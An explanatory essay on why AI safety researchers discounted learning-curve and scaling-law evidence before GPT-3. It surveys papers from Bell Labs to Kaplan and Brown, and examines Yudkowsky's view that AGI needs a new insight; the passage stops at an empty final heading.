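# Why AI safety researchers discounted scaling evidence before GPT-3

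## What counted as scaling evidence, and who the safety researchers were

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is a language model, a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of a text. It has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more than a hundred times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI changed fairly little else between the two, yet GPT-3 could learn tasks such as unscrambling anagrams or simple arithmetic from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Over the following years, the leading AI companies began to plan their models around curves that relate size, data and computing power to performance.

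Such curves existed before 2020, and a few groups had published them for language models. The safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and forum writers who worked on preventing harm from advanced AI, was among those with most reason to care. Its members expected AI to transform the world and regarded the timing as part of their subject. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of the "emerging field" for newcomers, included predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work a human can) would first appear. Given these expectations, it is odd that most of the community gave the curves little weight before GPT-3.

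### Loss, learning curves and power laws

Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next character (or word fragment). The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the character that actually came next. If the model treats all 256 possible byte values as equally likely, p is always 1/256 and the loss is 8 bits per character. If it always gives the correct character a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit per character.

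*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes what a model learns as its prediction loss falls. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces takes the loss from 8 bits to about 5. Spelling and punctuation bring it to 3 or 4, and associations between words bring it to a little under 3. The sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. Between 1 and 2 bits, the samples can pass for human writing for at least a few sentences, but then they tend to contradict themselves or drift off topic. People doing the same prediction task reach roughly 0.7 bits.

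A learning curve plots loss, or error, against one of the inputs to training: the amount of data, the number of parameters, or the training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that the training run performs. Over a wide range the curve often follows a power law,

L = a·x^(−b)

where L is the loss, x is the input, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to their results. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b·log x, which is a straight line with slope −b. Every tenfold increase in x therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b), wherever one starts. A learning curve that follows a simple formula of this sort is a scaling law, and its attraction is practical: a laboratory can train a handful of small models, draw the line through them, and estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it.

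For GPT-3 the formula is L = 2.57·C^(−0.048), where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is what a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The loss here is per word fragment and in a different unit, so it can't be compared directly with the per-character figures above.) GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, and the formula puts its loss at 1.73. A thousand times more compute would bring that to 1.24. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 10 per cent, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times the compute. The same straight line can be read as evidence that more compute reliably helps or that it helps very little, depending on what one thinks a 10 per cent drop in loss is worth. The line can't continue for ever, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect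 reader. The loss has to level off somewhere above zero, and a pure power law doesn't show where.

Commentators often cite two other kinds of evidence for scaling, both weaker than a learning curve. One is a single impressive system such as AlphaGo Zero, which gives only one data point and so can't show a slope. The other is the compute trend, the growth over time in the training compute of the largest AI experiments. This trend shows how fast developers are increasing compute, but not how much the loss falls as they do.

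### From a falling loss to AGI

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging known neural-network methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a strong version, in which researchers who have an architecture that scales can just keep training larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen attributes a "weak" version to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. On that view, general intelligence still needs the right algorithms, which researchers must find more or less one brain function at a time, and scale then helps each of them. This is a different position, since it makes the missing algorithms the main obstacle.

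People who argue about scaling tend to conflate three claims: that loss falls predictably as models grow, that lower loss brings new abilities, and that continued scaling leads to AGI. Many sensible people accepted the first and rejected the other two.

Anyone with enough computers can check the claim that loss falls predictably, but it is harder to show that lower loss brings new abilities. Branwen argues that it does, because some kinds of understanding barely affect the average loss. Any English speaker would notice the mistake in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream", but a model that always gets such pronouns right beats one that guesses them at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track over ten sentences of whether somebody is alive or dead reduces the loss by far less. On this argument, the last small reductions in loss must come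 from learning causality, common sense and reasoning, because the model has already learned everything easier.

This is a good argument, but if a whole ability can depend on a hundredth of a bit of loss, nobody can tell from a smooth curve which ability will appear at which point. Branwen admits as much, answering "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had quantitatively predicted where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and giving much the same answer about what a further drop in loss would bring. Branwen also concedes that GPT-3's scores on the standard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) would not have led a reader to expect what the model could do. So before May 2020, even someone with a perfect scaling law had to guess at the important part, which was what larger models would be able to do.

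The step from there to AGI requires even more. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists ways it might have failed: there might not be enough text in the world to teach the subtle things, the necessary models might be absurdly large, the architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or training might keep adding facts without ever producing reasoning. "Predict text well enough and you must be intelligent" could have been true but impractical, like the algorithms theorists already had that solve every problem in principle but need a computer bigger than the universe. Branwen, one of the hypothesis's most committed defenders, wrote after GPT-3's results were known, and still reports having found the advocates of scaling close to numerology in 2004. Branwen also reports having thought, shortly before GPT-3, that the curves were starting to bend and that further growth might be hard to justify by 100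 billion parameters. Doubting scaling in 2018 was therefore a respectable position for a safety researcher.

### The safety community between 2014 and 2019

The community was small. Its oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. MIRI was also the largest group working only on AI safety, with about thirty staff at the end of 2019. It concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mixed technical work with strategy and policy. In 2018 its researchers published both a research agenda for AI governance and an argument that nobody can deduce a person's values from behaviour without assuming something about how that person errs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer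 scientist Stuart Russell set up at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, also spent much of its time on how a machine might infer what people want.

The safety teams at the two big laboratories stayed closer to current machine learning. DeepMind's team built small grid worlds to test whether a learning agent causes side effects or games its reward. At OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, on the theory that lies are easier to refute than to defend.

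Open Philanthropy, which advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on giving away their multibillion-dollar fortune, funded much of this work. In 2018 it awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety, and published only a brief explanation of the grant. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace founded in Berkeley in 2014, was much smaller. It studied when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress would come in jumps, so of all these groups, its work was closest to reading learning curves. In 2018 it spent about $90,000, on two part-time employees, while MIRI spent $3.75 million. Forecasting was a small part of an already small field, though this comparison exaggerates that a little because people at FHI and elsewhere also did forecasting.

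Most of the technical work didn't require a view on scaling. A proof about inferring preferences holds whether the exponent b is 0.05 or 0.5, and a test for side effects is useful either way. That is a fairly innocent reason for some of the silence. But the curves did matter to the choice of what to work on. If AGI was going to grow out of ordinary machine learning, it made sense to study and experiment on present systems. If not, working directly on the problems of superintelligent agents looked better, even with no experiments to check the results. Donors choosing between MIRI and Russell's centre were in effect betting on the same question, and some said openly that they did not know how to weigh the two.

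Safety researchers also disagreed among themselves. In 2018 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in public over Christiano's plan to build safe systems largely within existing machine learning, by letting people with AI assistants supervise the training of slightly stronger AIs. Yudkowsky thought that the combined system would not inherit the good intentions of its parts, and that the method needed far too much human labour. In 2019 Eric Drexler, at FHI, argued that superhuman ability would arrive as a collection of specialised services, rather than as the single general agent that many on both sides expected. Amodei had helped to measure the compute trend that OpenAI published in May 2018, and was one of the few who took scaling seriously early. Most safety researchers discounted the evidence, but some who worked alongside them and read the same papers did not, which makes the discounting hard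 to explain by lack of access alone.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) observe in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that most earlier writings on the danger of misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with human interests) argued in abstract terms, particularly those of classical AI, rather than grounding their arguments in modern machine learning. Classical AI is roughly the tradition in which a designer gives a program an explicit goal and a procedure for finding actions that achieve it. Many in the community did apparently share this vocabulary, which could have kept them from treating learning curves as evidence. An agent described by a goal and a search procedure has no parameter count or training set, so a plot of loss against parameters doesn't correspond to anything in the argument.

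There are reasons to be cautious about how much this explains. Ngo and colleagues assert the pattern without counting anything, in the introduction to a paper meant to fill the gap they describe. Their examples include Bostrom's 2014 book, a 2016 piece by Yudkowsky, and Russell's 2019 book, but also two works from 2022, when everyone in the field knew about GPT-3. Writers evidently kept to the abstract style after they had seen the evidence, perhaps because they wanted arguments that would hold for any kind of AGI. The observation is also about the case for worrying, and it fits the technical research less well, because teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were running experiments on neural networks throughout.

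### Overlooking, setting aside, reversing

"Discounted" can mean several things. A researcher may have overlooked a scaling curve because it appeared in a literature they did not read. They may have known the curve but set it aside as irrelevant, typically by granting that loss falls predictably but denying that much about general intelligence follows from this. Or they may have thought the evidence relevant but reversed it, drawing the opposite conclusion from scaling's advocates. For example, someone might see training costs rising rapidly, work out that no budget can keep up for long, and expect AI progress to slow down.

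Researchers could overlook scaling evidence, set it aside, or take it to support the opposite conclusion, and each calls for a different verdict. Overlooking the curves was a mistake to the extent that they were easy to find. Setting evidence aside was reasonable if the reason was good, and some reasons were. Whether the opposite conclusion was sound depends on its arithmetic and its assumptions about money. One person could also do all three with different pieces of evidence. GPT-2 illustrates the difference between knowing about a system and learning from its scaling curve. When OpenAI announced it in 2019, the company at first held back the full model for fear of misuse. Outside researchers rebuilt it at least in part, and people from OpenAI and MIRI persuaded them not to release the copy. MIRI's people clearly knew about the model, but they may not have drawn any conclusion from the way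 its performance changed with size.

These responses also left different written records. People who set evidence aside usually gave a reason, and people who reversed it had to cite it, but people who overlooked it wrote nothing about it. Such silence is especially hard to interpret in this period, because MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new results internal by default, and by 2019 much of the community's discussion of strategy took place in private documents. Someone who published nothing about learning curves may have missed them or may have argued about them at length in private.

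## The scattered record of learning curves before 2020

Perhaps most safety researchers gave the curves little weight because they never saw them, or saw one and had no reason to connect it with the others. The evidence built up over 27 years in papers about reading handwriting, checking grammar, planning hardware and designing image classifiers. None was about AGI, so someone who worried about AGI could easily have missed them all. Even a researcher who found the papers could have had trouble interpreting them, so it also matters what a reader would have learned from each one.

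### Handwritten digits and confusable words

At AT&T Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s, training one network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits took three weeks, so researchers could not try every design on the full set. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, looked for a reliable way to predict which designs deserved the machine time. They trained each network on several smaller sets and modelled its error on new images as

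E = c + k·n^(−α)

where n is the number of training examples, c is the error that remains however many examples there are, and k and α are constants. As n grows, the error on new images falls towards c, while the error on the training images climbs towards it. On logarithmic axes, the gap between the two errors is then a straight line, and their sum stays roughly constant at 2c. A few cheap runs are enough to draw both lines and read off all three constants.

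Cortes and colleagues varied only the amount of data. After training on 12,000 images, they predicted that a modified version of LeNet, an established digit-reading network, would have less than half the original's error once trained on all 60,000. The result of the full training was close to their prediction. Their power-law exponents lay between 1/2 and 1, so halving the part of the error that more data could remove took two to four times the data. Harder tasks had smaller exponents, and no theory of the time explained why.

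Eight years later, Banko and Brill (2001), two researchers at Microsoft, wanted a better grammar checker and decided to test the effect of more data before trying cleverer algorithms. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* reports their results on the task of picking the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so the training data cost nothing. They trained four fairly simple learning programs on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the largest training set was a thousand times bigger than any used before for this task. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. The curves were roughly "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points. This trend differs from the Bell Labs law in that it has to stop at 100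 per cent accuracy and gives no exponent to compare.

In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill also plotted accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" for training sets of up to 1 million words. On a linear axis, the curve seemed to flatten, as others had found with programs that parse sentences. Yet the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on 1 million. Banko and Brill wanted their field to spend more effort on collecting text and less on comparing algorithms on small samples. But they also examined the mistakes one program still made after training on a billion words. In 42 per cent of them, the neighbouring words that the program looked at didn't settle the choice, so more data would not have helped. The results could support both scaling and the view that scaling runs out, and they came from a single narrow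 task.

### Baidu's curves for four domains

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) came much closer to what a forecaster of AGI would have wanted. The team worked at the research arm of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and used about 50 years of processor time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each domain, they started with a small sample of the training data, often around 0.1 per cent, and roughly doubled it at each step, searching each time for the model that did best with that much data. The models therefore grew with the data, but the horizontal axis of the plots showed only the amount of data.

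Error followed a power law in every domain. For word-level language models, the curve covered a 400-fold range of data, from 0.1 to 40 per cent of a collection of about a billion words. The table gives the exponents that Hestness and colleagues report and the increase in data needed to halve the error at each exponent.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
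| Language modelling, by word | loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | wrong word fragments | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | loss | 0.350 | 7 times |

Most theoretical work had predicted an exponent of 1/2 or 1, and nobody could explain why the measured values were so much smaller. A better architecture moved the whole curve down but did not change its slope. Two quite different kinds of word-level model, for example, had almost the same exponent.

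The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, because the exponent depends on the measure of error. For the same image networks, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.309 when they counted how often the first guess was wrong, and 0.488 when they counted how often the right answer was missing from the first five guesses. Measures also varied across studies. Bell Labs counted misread digits. Banko and Brill saw a straight line in accuracy, while Hestness and colleagues saw a power law in error in the same results. Without a common metric, readers could not put the published curves on one plot or tell whether they agreed.

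### Why a regular curve could look like bad news

The most worrying number for anyone hoping that language models would lead to AGI was the 0.066. If the training data grow by a factor k, the loss changes by a factor of k^(−0.066). Halving the loss therefore requires

k^(−0.066) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.066) = 2^15.15 ≈ 36,000

The amount of data needed to halve the loss is sensitive to small changes in the exponent, but it is discouragingly large in each case. Hestness and colleagues give 0.0656 in their main text, which implies 39,000 times as much data, and 0.070 for one of the architectures, which implies 20,000 times as much. The largest sample on the curve had about 400 million words, so halving its loss would take some 14 trillion. The web scrape that OpenAI later drew on for GPT-3 held nearly a trillion, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues,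 2020). Ten times the data would lower the loss by only 14 per cent.

A reader in 2017 could accept every measurement in the Baidu paper and still conclude that language models were a poor route to AGI. In theory, the exponent was 1/2, which meant that four times the data would halve the error. Language had the smallest exponents in the study, and changing the architecture didn't improve them. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve significantly, and that the possible gains were "immense" if somebody could make the curve steeper. Their largest runs had already used all of their processors' memory, and the longest had taken six weeks. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), projected how much data each domain would need to reach a target error rate, and language again needed the most.

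Hestness and colleagues saw the curves' predictable returns as a reason to build faster machines and collect more data, because a company could now estimate what an improvement would cost.

Halving the loss is also a somewhat unfair test, because text may be too unpredictable for any model to achieve it. If Branwen's later argument about small reductions in loss is right, a 14 per cent reduction might matter a great deal. But in 2017 this was speculation, whereas the factor of 36,000 followed from published data.

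### Adding parameters and compute

The Baidu curves left a practical question open. If a laboratory makes its model ten times larger and keeps the same data, how much does it gain? Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, answered this by varying data and parameters separately, on six sets of images and three of text. For the largest text collection, they used between 3 million and 100 million words, and models with between about 10,000 and 41 million parameters. Their formula, leaving out a correction for models too small to do better than guessing, is

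E = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that neither can remove. If m stays fixed while n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second becomes a floor. Adding data then stops helping, although nothing is wrong with the method, and the remedy is a larger model. This is a useful thing to know when a learning curve flattens.

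Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict large ones. The small runs used at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, yet the predictions for full-size models on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million images, and on the largest text collection were typically within 5 per cent of the measured error. They fixed the rule for enlarging a model in advance, so they avoided the compute-heavy search for the best model at each size that the Baidu team had needed. But they did not treat compute as a separate input, and their largest text model was nearly forty times smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced that February. OpenAI's 2018 chart showed the trend in compute but included no measure of performance.

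In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues finally studied data, parameters and compute together in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (word fragments), and measured the effect of compute as it varied by a factor of about a hundred million. They used the same loss throughout and mostly a single architecture. When the other inputs were not the limit, the loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute.

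These slopes were hardly better than Baidu's. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the data, and about a million times the compute even when it is divided optimally between the two. Anyone discouraged by the 2017 curve could have found the 2020 results just as discouraging. Kaplan and colleagues were more encouraging about how to use additional compute. They found that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. The details of the design mattered little, and changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly. Larger models also learned more from each example, which made the shortage of text look less serious.

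Baidu and OpenAI found different relationships between model size and data. At Baidu, the best model size grew more slowly than the data, so a word-level model ten times larger was matched with nearly 30 times the data. At OpenAI, a model ten times larger needed only five or six times the data to avoid overfitting (memorising its training examples and doing worse on new ones). So before 2020, a reader who used Baidu's ratio to estimate the cost of a very large language model would have assumed far more text than was needed under OpenAI's ratio.

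Kaplan and colleagues were fairly cautious about extrapolating their scaling laws. Their formulas contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. The training they recommended uses so little extra data that, by the data formula, the loss can't keep falling as fast as the compute formula predicts. They thought this point was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 would use about a third of that compute. They also had no theory of why the laws held, and they listed as an open question whether a lower loss would make models better at useful language tasks. They suggested that smooth progress in the loss might conceal changes in ability that would look abrupt.

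### From loss to abilities

GPT-3 tested that question. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The text was mostly a filtered scrape of the web, plus books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. The loss continued to follow a power law over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only a slight departure. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula for parameters, a model a hundred times larger has a loss about 30 per cent lower, provided it has enough data.

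Brown and colleagues' new contribution was to test the finished models by giving each one a description of a task, usually with some worked examples (typically 10 to 100), without changing its parameters. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the models were given examples. GPT-3 scored 86 per cent on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage; the previous best was 68. Shortly before, another group had argued that adding more hardware and data "is not the path forward", citing how little a doubling of model size had improved results on the same benchmark.

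LAMBADA also shows why small models were a poor guide to what large ones could do. Presenting the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. A researcher who tried the idea in 2018 on a model of that size would have had good reason to drop it.

Loss was still only loosely linked to ability. GPT-2 had scored 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries. GPT-3 scored 15 per cent without examples and 30 with them, while an 11-billion-parameter system trained specifically for such questions scored 37. GPT-3 also did poorly on several tests of reading comprehension and inference. But Brown and colleagues had shown that a predictable fall in loss came with broad gains on tasks people recognised, which no earlier learning-curve paper had done on anything like this scale.

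### How hard the evidence was to find

Even specialists missed part of the record. Hestness and colleagues reviewed learning-curve research back to 1988, including the statistical theory that Cortes and colleagues had relied on, but did not cite the experiment Cortes and colleagues ran at Bell Labs. They also wrote that researchers had yet to settle whether power laws hold across most of deep learning. A philosopher at Oxford or a logician in Berkeley could certainly have missed several earlier papers, since even a team that used 50 years of processor time to study the subject missed one.

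The 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues was free to read and gave its main result in the title. An afternoon with it was enough to learn that deep learning improves predictably with scale, without assembling 27 years of literature. From September 2019 the earlier work was even easier to find, because Rosenfeld and colleagues discussed Hestness, Banko and Brill, and several other studies of data and error in a single paragraph. The fact that the curves appeared in engineering papers is therefore a weak excuse for a whole community that cared about forecasting AGI.

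Some members of the community did know of this evidence. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier speech-recognition paper, with Dario Amodei as first author, that measured how errors fell as a model of fixed size received more data. Amodei had thus published a learning curve before he worked on AI safety at OpenAI. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts, so at least two prominent safety researchers outside the author list knew of the work before GPT-3 appeared. This is little evidence of what either had read in 2017, or of what MIRI's mathematicians were reading at any time.

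A more direct test would be to search what the community wrote on LessWrong, the forum where many of its members argued; in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's regular digest of new research; and on the AI Impacts website. Discussion of Hestness or Rosenfeld there before 2020 would suggest that the community set the evidence aside, while the absence of any would make it more likely that the community overlooked it. The papers were easy to miss, but showing that most people missed them would require a thorough search of those archives.

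The scattering of the evidence is a reasonable explanation for why researchers discounted it up to 2017, when someone would have had to connect digit recognition with grammar checking to see a pattern at all. The explanation is weaker for 2018 and 2019. AI Impacts, with its two part-time employees, may well have had no time to read the Baidu paper, but the wider community had enough people to do so. From January 2020 the scattering explains very little, although only four months remained before GPT-3.

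Missing the 2017 paper may also have mattered less than it seems to in hindsight. A careful reader would have concluded that language models improve regularly but need vast resources to do so, with unknown effects on their abilities. That should have made scaling seem more likely to matter, but far from certain to. It should also have prompted someone to ask what abilities came with the lower loss of larger models. No safety organisation could have afforded to answer this at GPT-3's scale, but the groundwork was affordable. Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of them at universities, had measured the effects of data and model size using text models of at most 41 million parameters, and a funder that cared about timelines could have paid for a similar study.

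## The expectation that general intelligence would need a new insight

Anyone who thought AGI required a new idea would have seen little reason to study learning curves. On this view, researchers did not yet understand the structure of intelligence, and until they did, making networks larger would not make them generally intelligent. Even if the published curves were accurate, they would be almost useless for estimating when AGI would arrive.

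Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was the best-known advocate of this view in the safety community. Many people in that community first learned about AI safety from his essays, so his opinion of neural networks probably influenced people well beyond MIRI, though it is hard to say how much.

### Copying the brain without understanding it

*The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007), Yudkowsky's essay about originality, uses neural networks as an example. He complains that people outside AI all have the same "revolutionary" idea, that researchers should build networks that work like the human brain because logical programs have failed. He calls this a "cached thought", an answer that people retrieve without thinking, and remarks that after three decades of this idea there is still no general intelligence.

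That is mostly mockery, but Yudkowsky gave the argument behind it in essays from 2008. In one of them, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he complains that people judge an AI proposal by its camp rather than by how it works. He objected to reasoning from resemblance. Brains and artificial networks are both parallel, interconnected and complicated, but two things that share one property need not share another. Even an earthworm's brain is a network of neurons. Yudkowsky thought the artificial networks of the time resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Perhaps brains work well because evolution improved them for so long, and the neurons are incidental.

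He did admire one neural network, which controlled a robot. It had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation. Its builders had worked from a detailed study of biology and knew what every part did. Evidently he accepted neural networks as long as their designers understood them.

His parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) deals more directly with computing power. In it, people can add but don't know how they do it, and experts argue about how to build a machine that adds. One wants the machine to learn arithmetic by reading the Web. Another expects success when computers match the brain's processing power, and uses Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) to predict that this will happen in a particular half-hour in April 2031. The parable implies that anyone who knows what addition is can build an adder from very simple parts, but until someone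 knows, more hardware won't help and hardware trends can't be used to predict when a machine will add.

The parable works only if intelligence is like addition, which is compact and becomes easy once someone understands it. If intelligence is closer to a huge collection of learned skills, having a machine read the Web is a sensible way to build it.

Yudkowsky also knew that natural selection had produced intelligence without understanding how it works. In another 2008 essay, he listed five ways people hoped to get AI, including running the best available neural-network algorithms on powerful computers. He wrote that all five let people believe they could build AI without knowing how intelligence works. He was extremely sceptical of them, but apparently accepted that some would succeed with enough time and resources.

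Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, involves no understanding of intelligence, and it needs vast amounts of data and computing power to produce useful results. So Yudkowsky may have been right that building a mind without understanding it is very inefficient, but wrong about whether anyone could afford to do it. Inventions can work before their inventors understand them: the Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon while believing that smoke lifted it. Learning curves are evidence about what building a mind this way would cost, so someone who expected to need a new insight for this reason had more cause than most to look at them.

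### Dating AGI from hardware

The rival approach was to forecast AGI from the growth of computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the processing power of the brain and extrapolated the trend in computers to find when they would match it. Yudkowsky has cited Moravec as an example of a failed hardware forecast, claiming that he predicted AGI for 2010, but it is doubtful that he did. Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010, but he expected personal computers to take much longer, and he thought progress depended on the machines most researchers could use. In the relevant section of his book, he predicted human equivalence in forty years, which would be 2028.

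Even so, the insight view gives a coherent reason for ignoring a smooth learning curve. Suppose that in 2017 someone gave the scaling hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then read the Baidu paper. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(curve | scaling is enough) / P(curve | an insight is missing)

If a smooth curve is three times as likely when scaling is enough as when it isn't, seeing one raises the probability that scaling is enough from 10 to 25 per cent. But someone might expect a program to get steadily better at predicting text even by a method that never leads to general intelligence. They would think the curve about equally likely either way, so their probability would stay near 10 per cent.

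This reasoning contains no logical error, but it makes the insight view hard to test, because no curve of falling loss can count against it. People who held the view needed to name some other result that would surprise them. An obvious candidate was a single system that gained many abilities nobody had designed, simply by being made larger. GPT-3 fits that description fairly well, but it did not appear until 2020.

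Baidu found that better architectures did not change the slope of the learning curve, so the ideas researchers were having only reduced the data needed by a certain proportion. Someone who expected general intelligence to need a new insight could answer that these were the wrong ideas, and that the right one would have a different effect.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky also expected the decisive progress to be sudden. He defended this view against the economist Robin Hanson in a debate that began on their shared blog in 2008 and resumed in person in 2011. He described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team adds a few deep insights to those already published and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI's improvements make it better at finding further improvements, and it soon becomes far more capable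 than its makers. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning the knowledge a system has accumulated.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this debate in a critique of Yudkowsky's forecasting. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, picks out four main reasons that Yudkowsky gave for expecting a few insights and a small computer to be enough:

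- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look very complicated beside human inventions such as operating systems.
- Humans far outdo chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky put down to a small improvement in the brain's architecture.
- Natural selection is a simple procedure, and it still managed to produce the human mind.

Garfinkel considers these reasons weak. The genome, for example, suggests a limit on how long the program has to be, perhaps ten million lines of code, but a short program can still need an enormous amount of computation. AGI could therefore be easy to write down and impossible to run in a basement. GPT-3 is roughly this kind of system, with a fairly simple design and a very expensive training run.

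The comparison with chimpanzees can support either side. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same general plan. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in ability. An advocate of scaling could also conclude that enlarging a design that already works brings abilities the smaller version lacked. The fossil record can't show which explanation is right, because the brain's size and organisation changed together.

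Yudkowsky expected a very large jump. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except for the final stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that pushing the AI to a critical point would take some years, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterward.

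*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restates the argument as a question about returns on investment. An AI puts its abilities into improving itself, and what matters is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The process resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each gain leads to another gain k times as large, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

For k below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. At k = 1 or above, the sum has no limit. A small change in k therefore determines whether an AI improves somewhat or keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky also thought past trends were a poor guide to the future, because they all came from human researchers whose brains were not getting any faster.

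If general intelligence requires a missing insight, extrapolating from current progress reveals very little about when it will arrive. Suppose the insight has a 3 per cent chance of turning up each year. The average wait is about 33 years. If a decade passes without the insight, the average remaining wait is still about 33 years, even if training compute has grown a thousandfold. Meanwhile, the systems people can observe look much the same whether the insight is two years away or fifty. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" relies partly on the same expectation that a new insight is needed.

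The assumption that the 3 per cent stays fixed is weak. More computing power lets researchers try more ideas, and it may let a crude method match a clever one. Yudkowsky accepted something like this in his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. But if hardware can make up for a lack of insight, the date of AGI depends on how fast it does so, which makes measurements like those Baidu published relevant again.

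### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

Yudkowsky took the surprise as support for his side against Hanson. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than the original, with one network instead of two. It learned only from games against itself, and within days it was stronger than the version that beat Lee. It did not need centuries of human Go knowledge, which Yudkowsky saw as evidence that architecture mattered more than content. He also pointed out that such rapid gains had not even required an AI that improves itself.

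The essay opens by noting that AlphaGo Zero uses four TPUs (Google's specialised chips for neural networks). That was enough hardware to play a match, but training needed vastly more because the program had to generate millions of games. The four chips make AlphaGo Zero look like a triumph of design, but it was also the largest experiment by training compute on OpenAI's 2018 chart. Both descriptions are accurate, and a single program isn't enough to tell how much of the gain came from design and how much from compute. Yudkowsky clearly thought hard about AlphaGo Zero, but he drew a lesson about architecture and the speed of progress, and gave little attention to the compute used in training.

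### The missing Facebook remark

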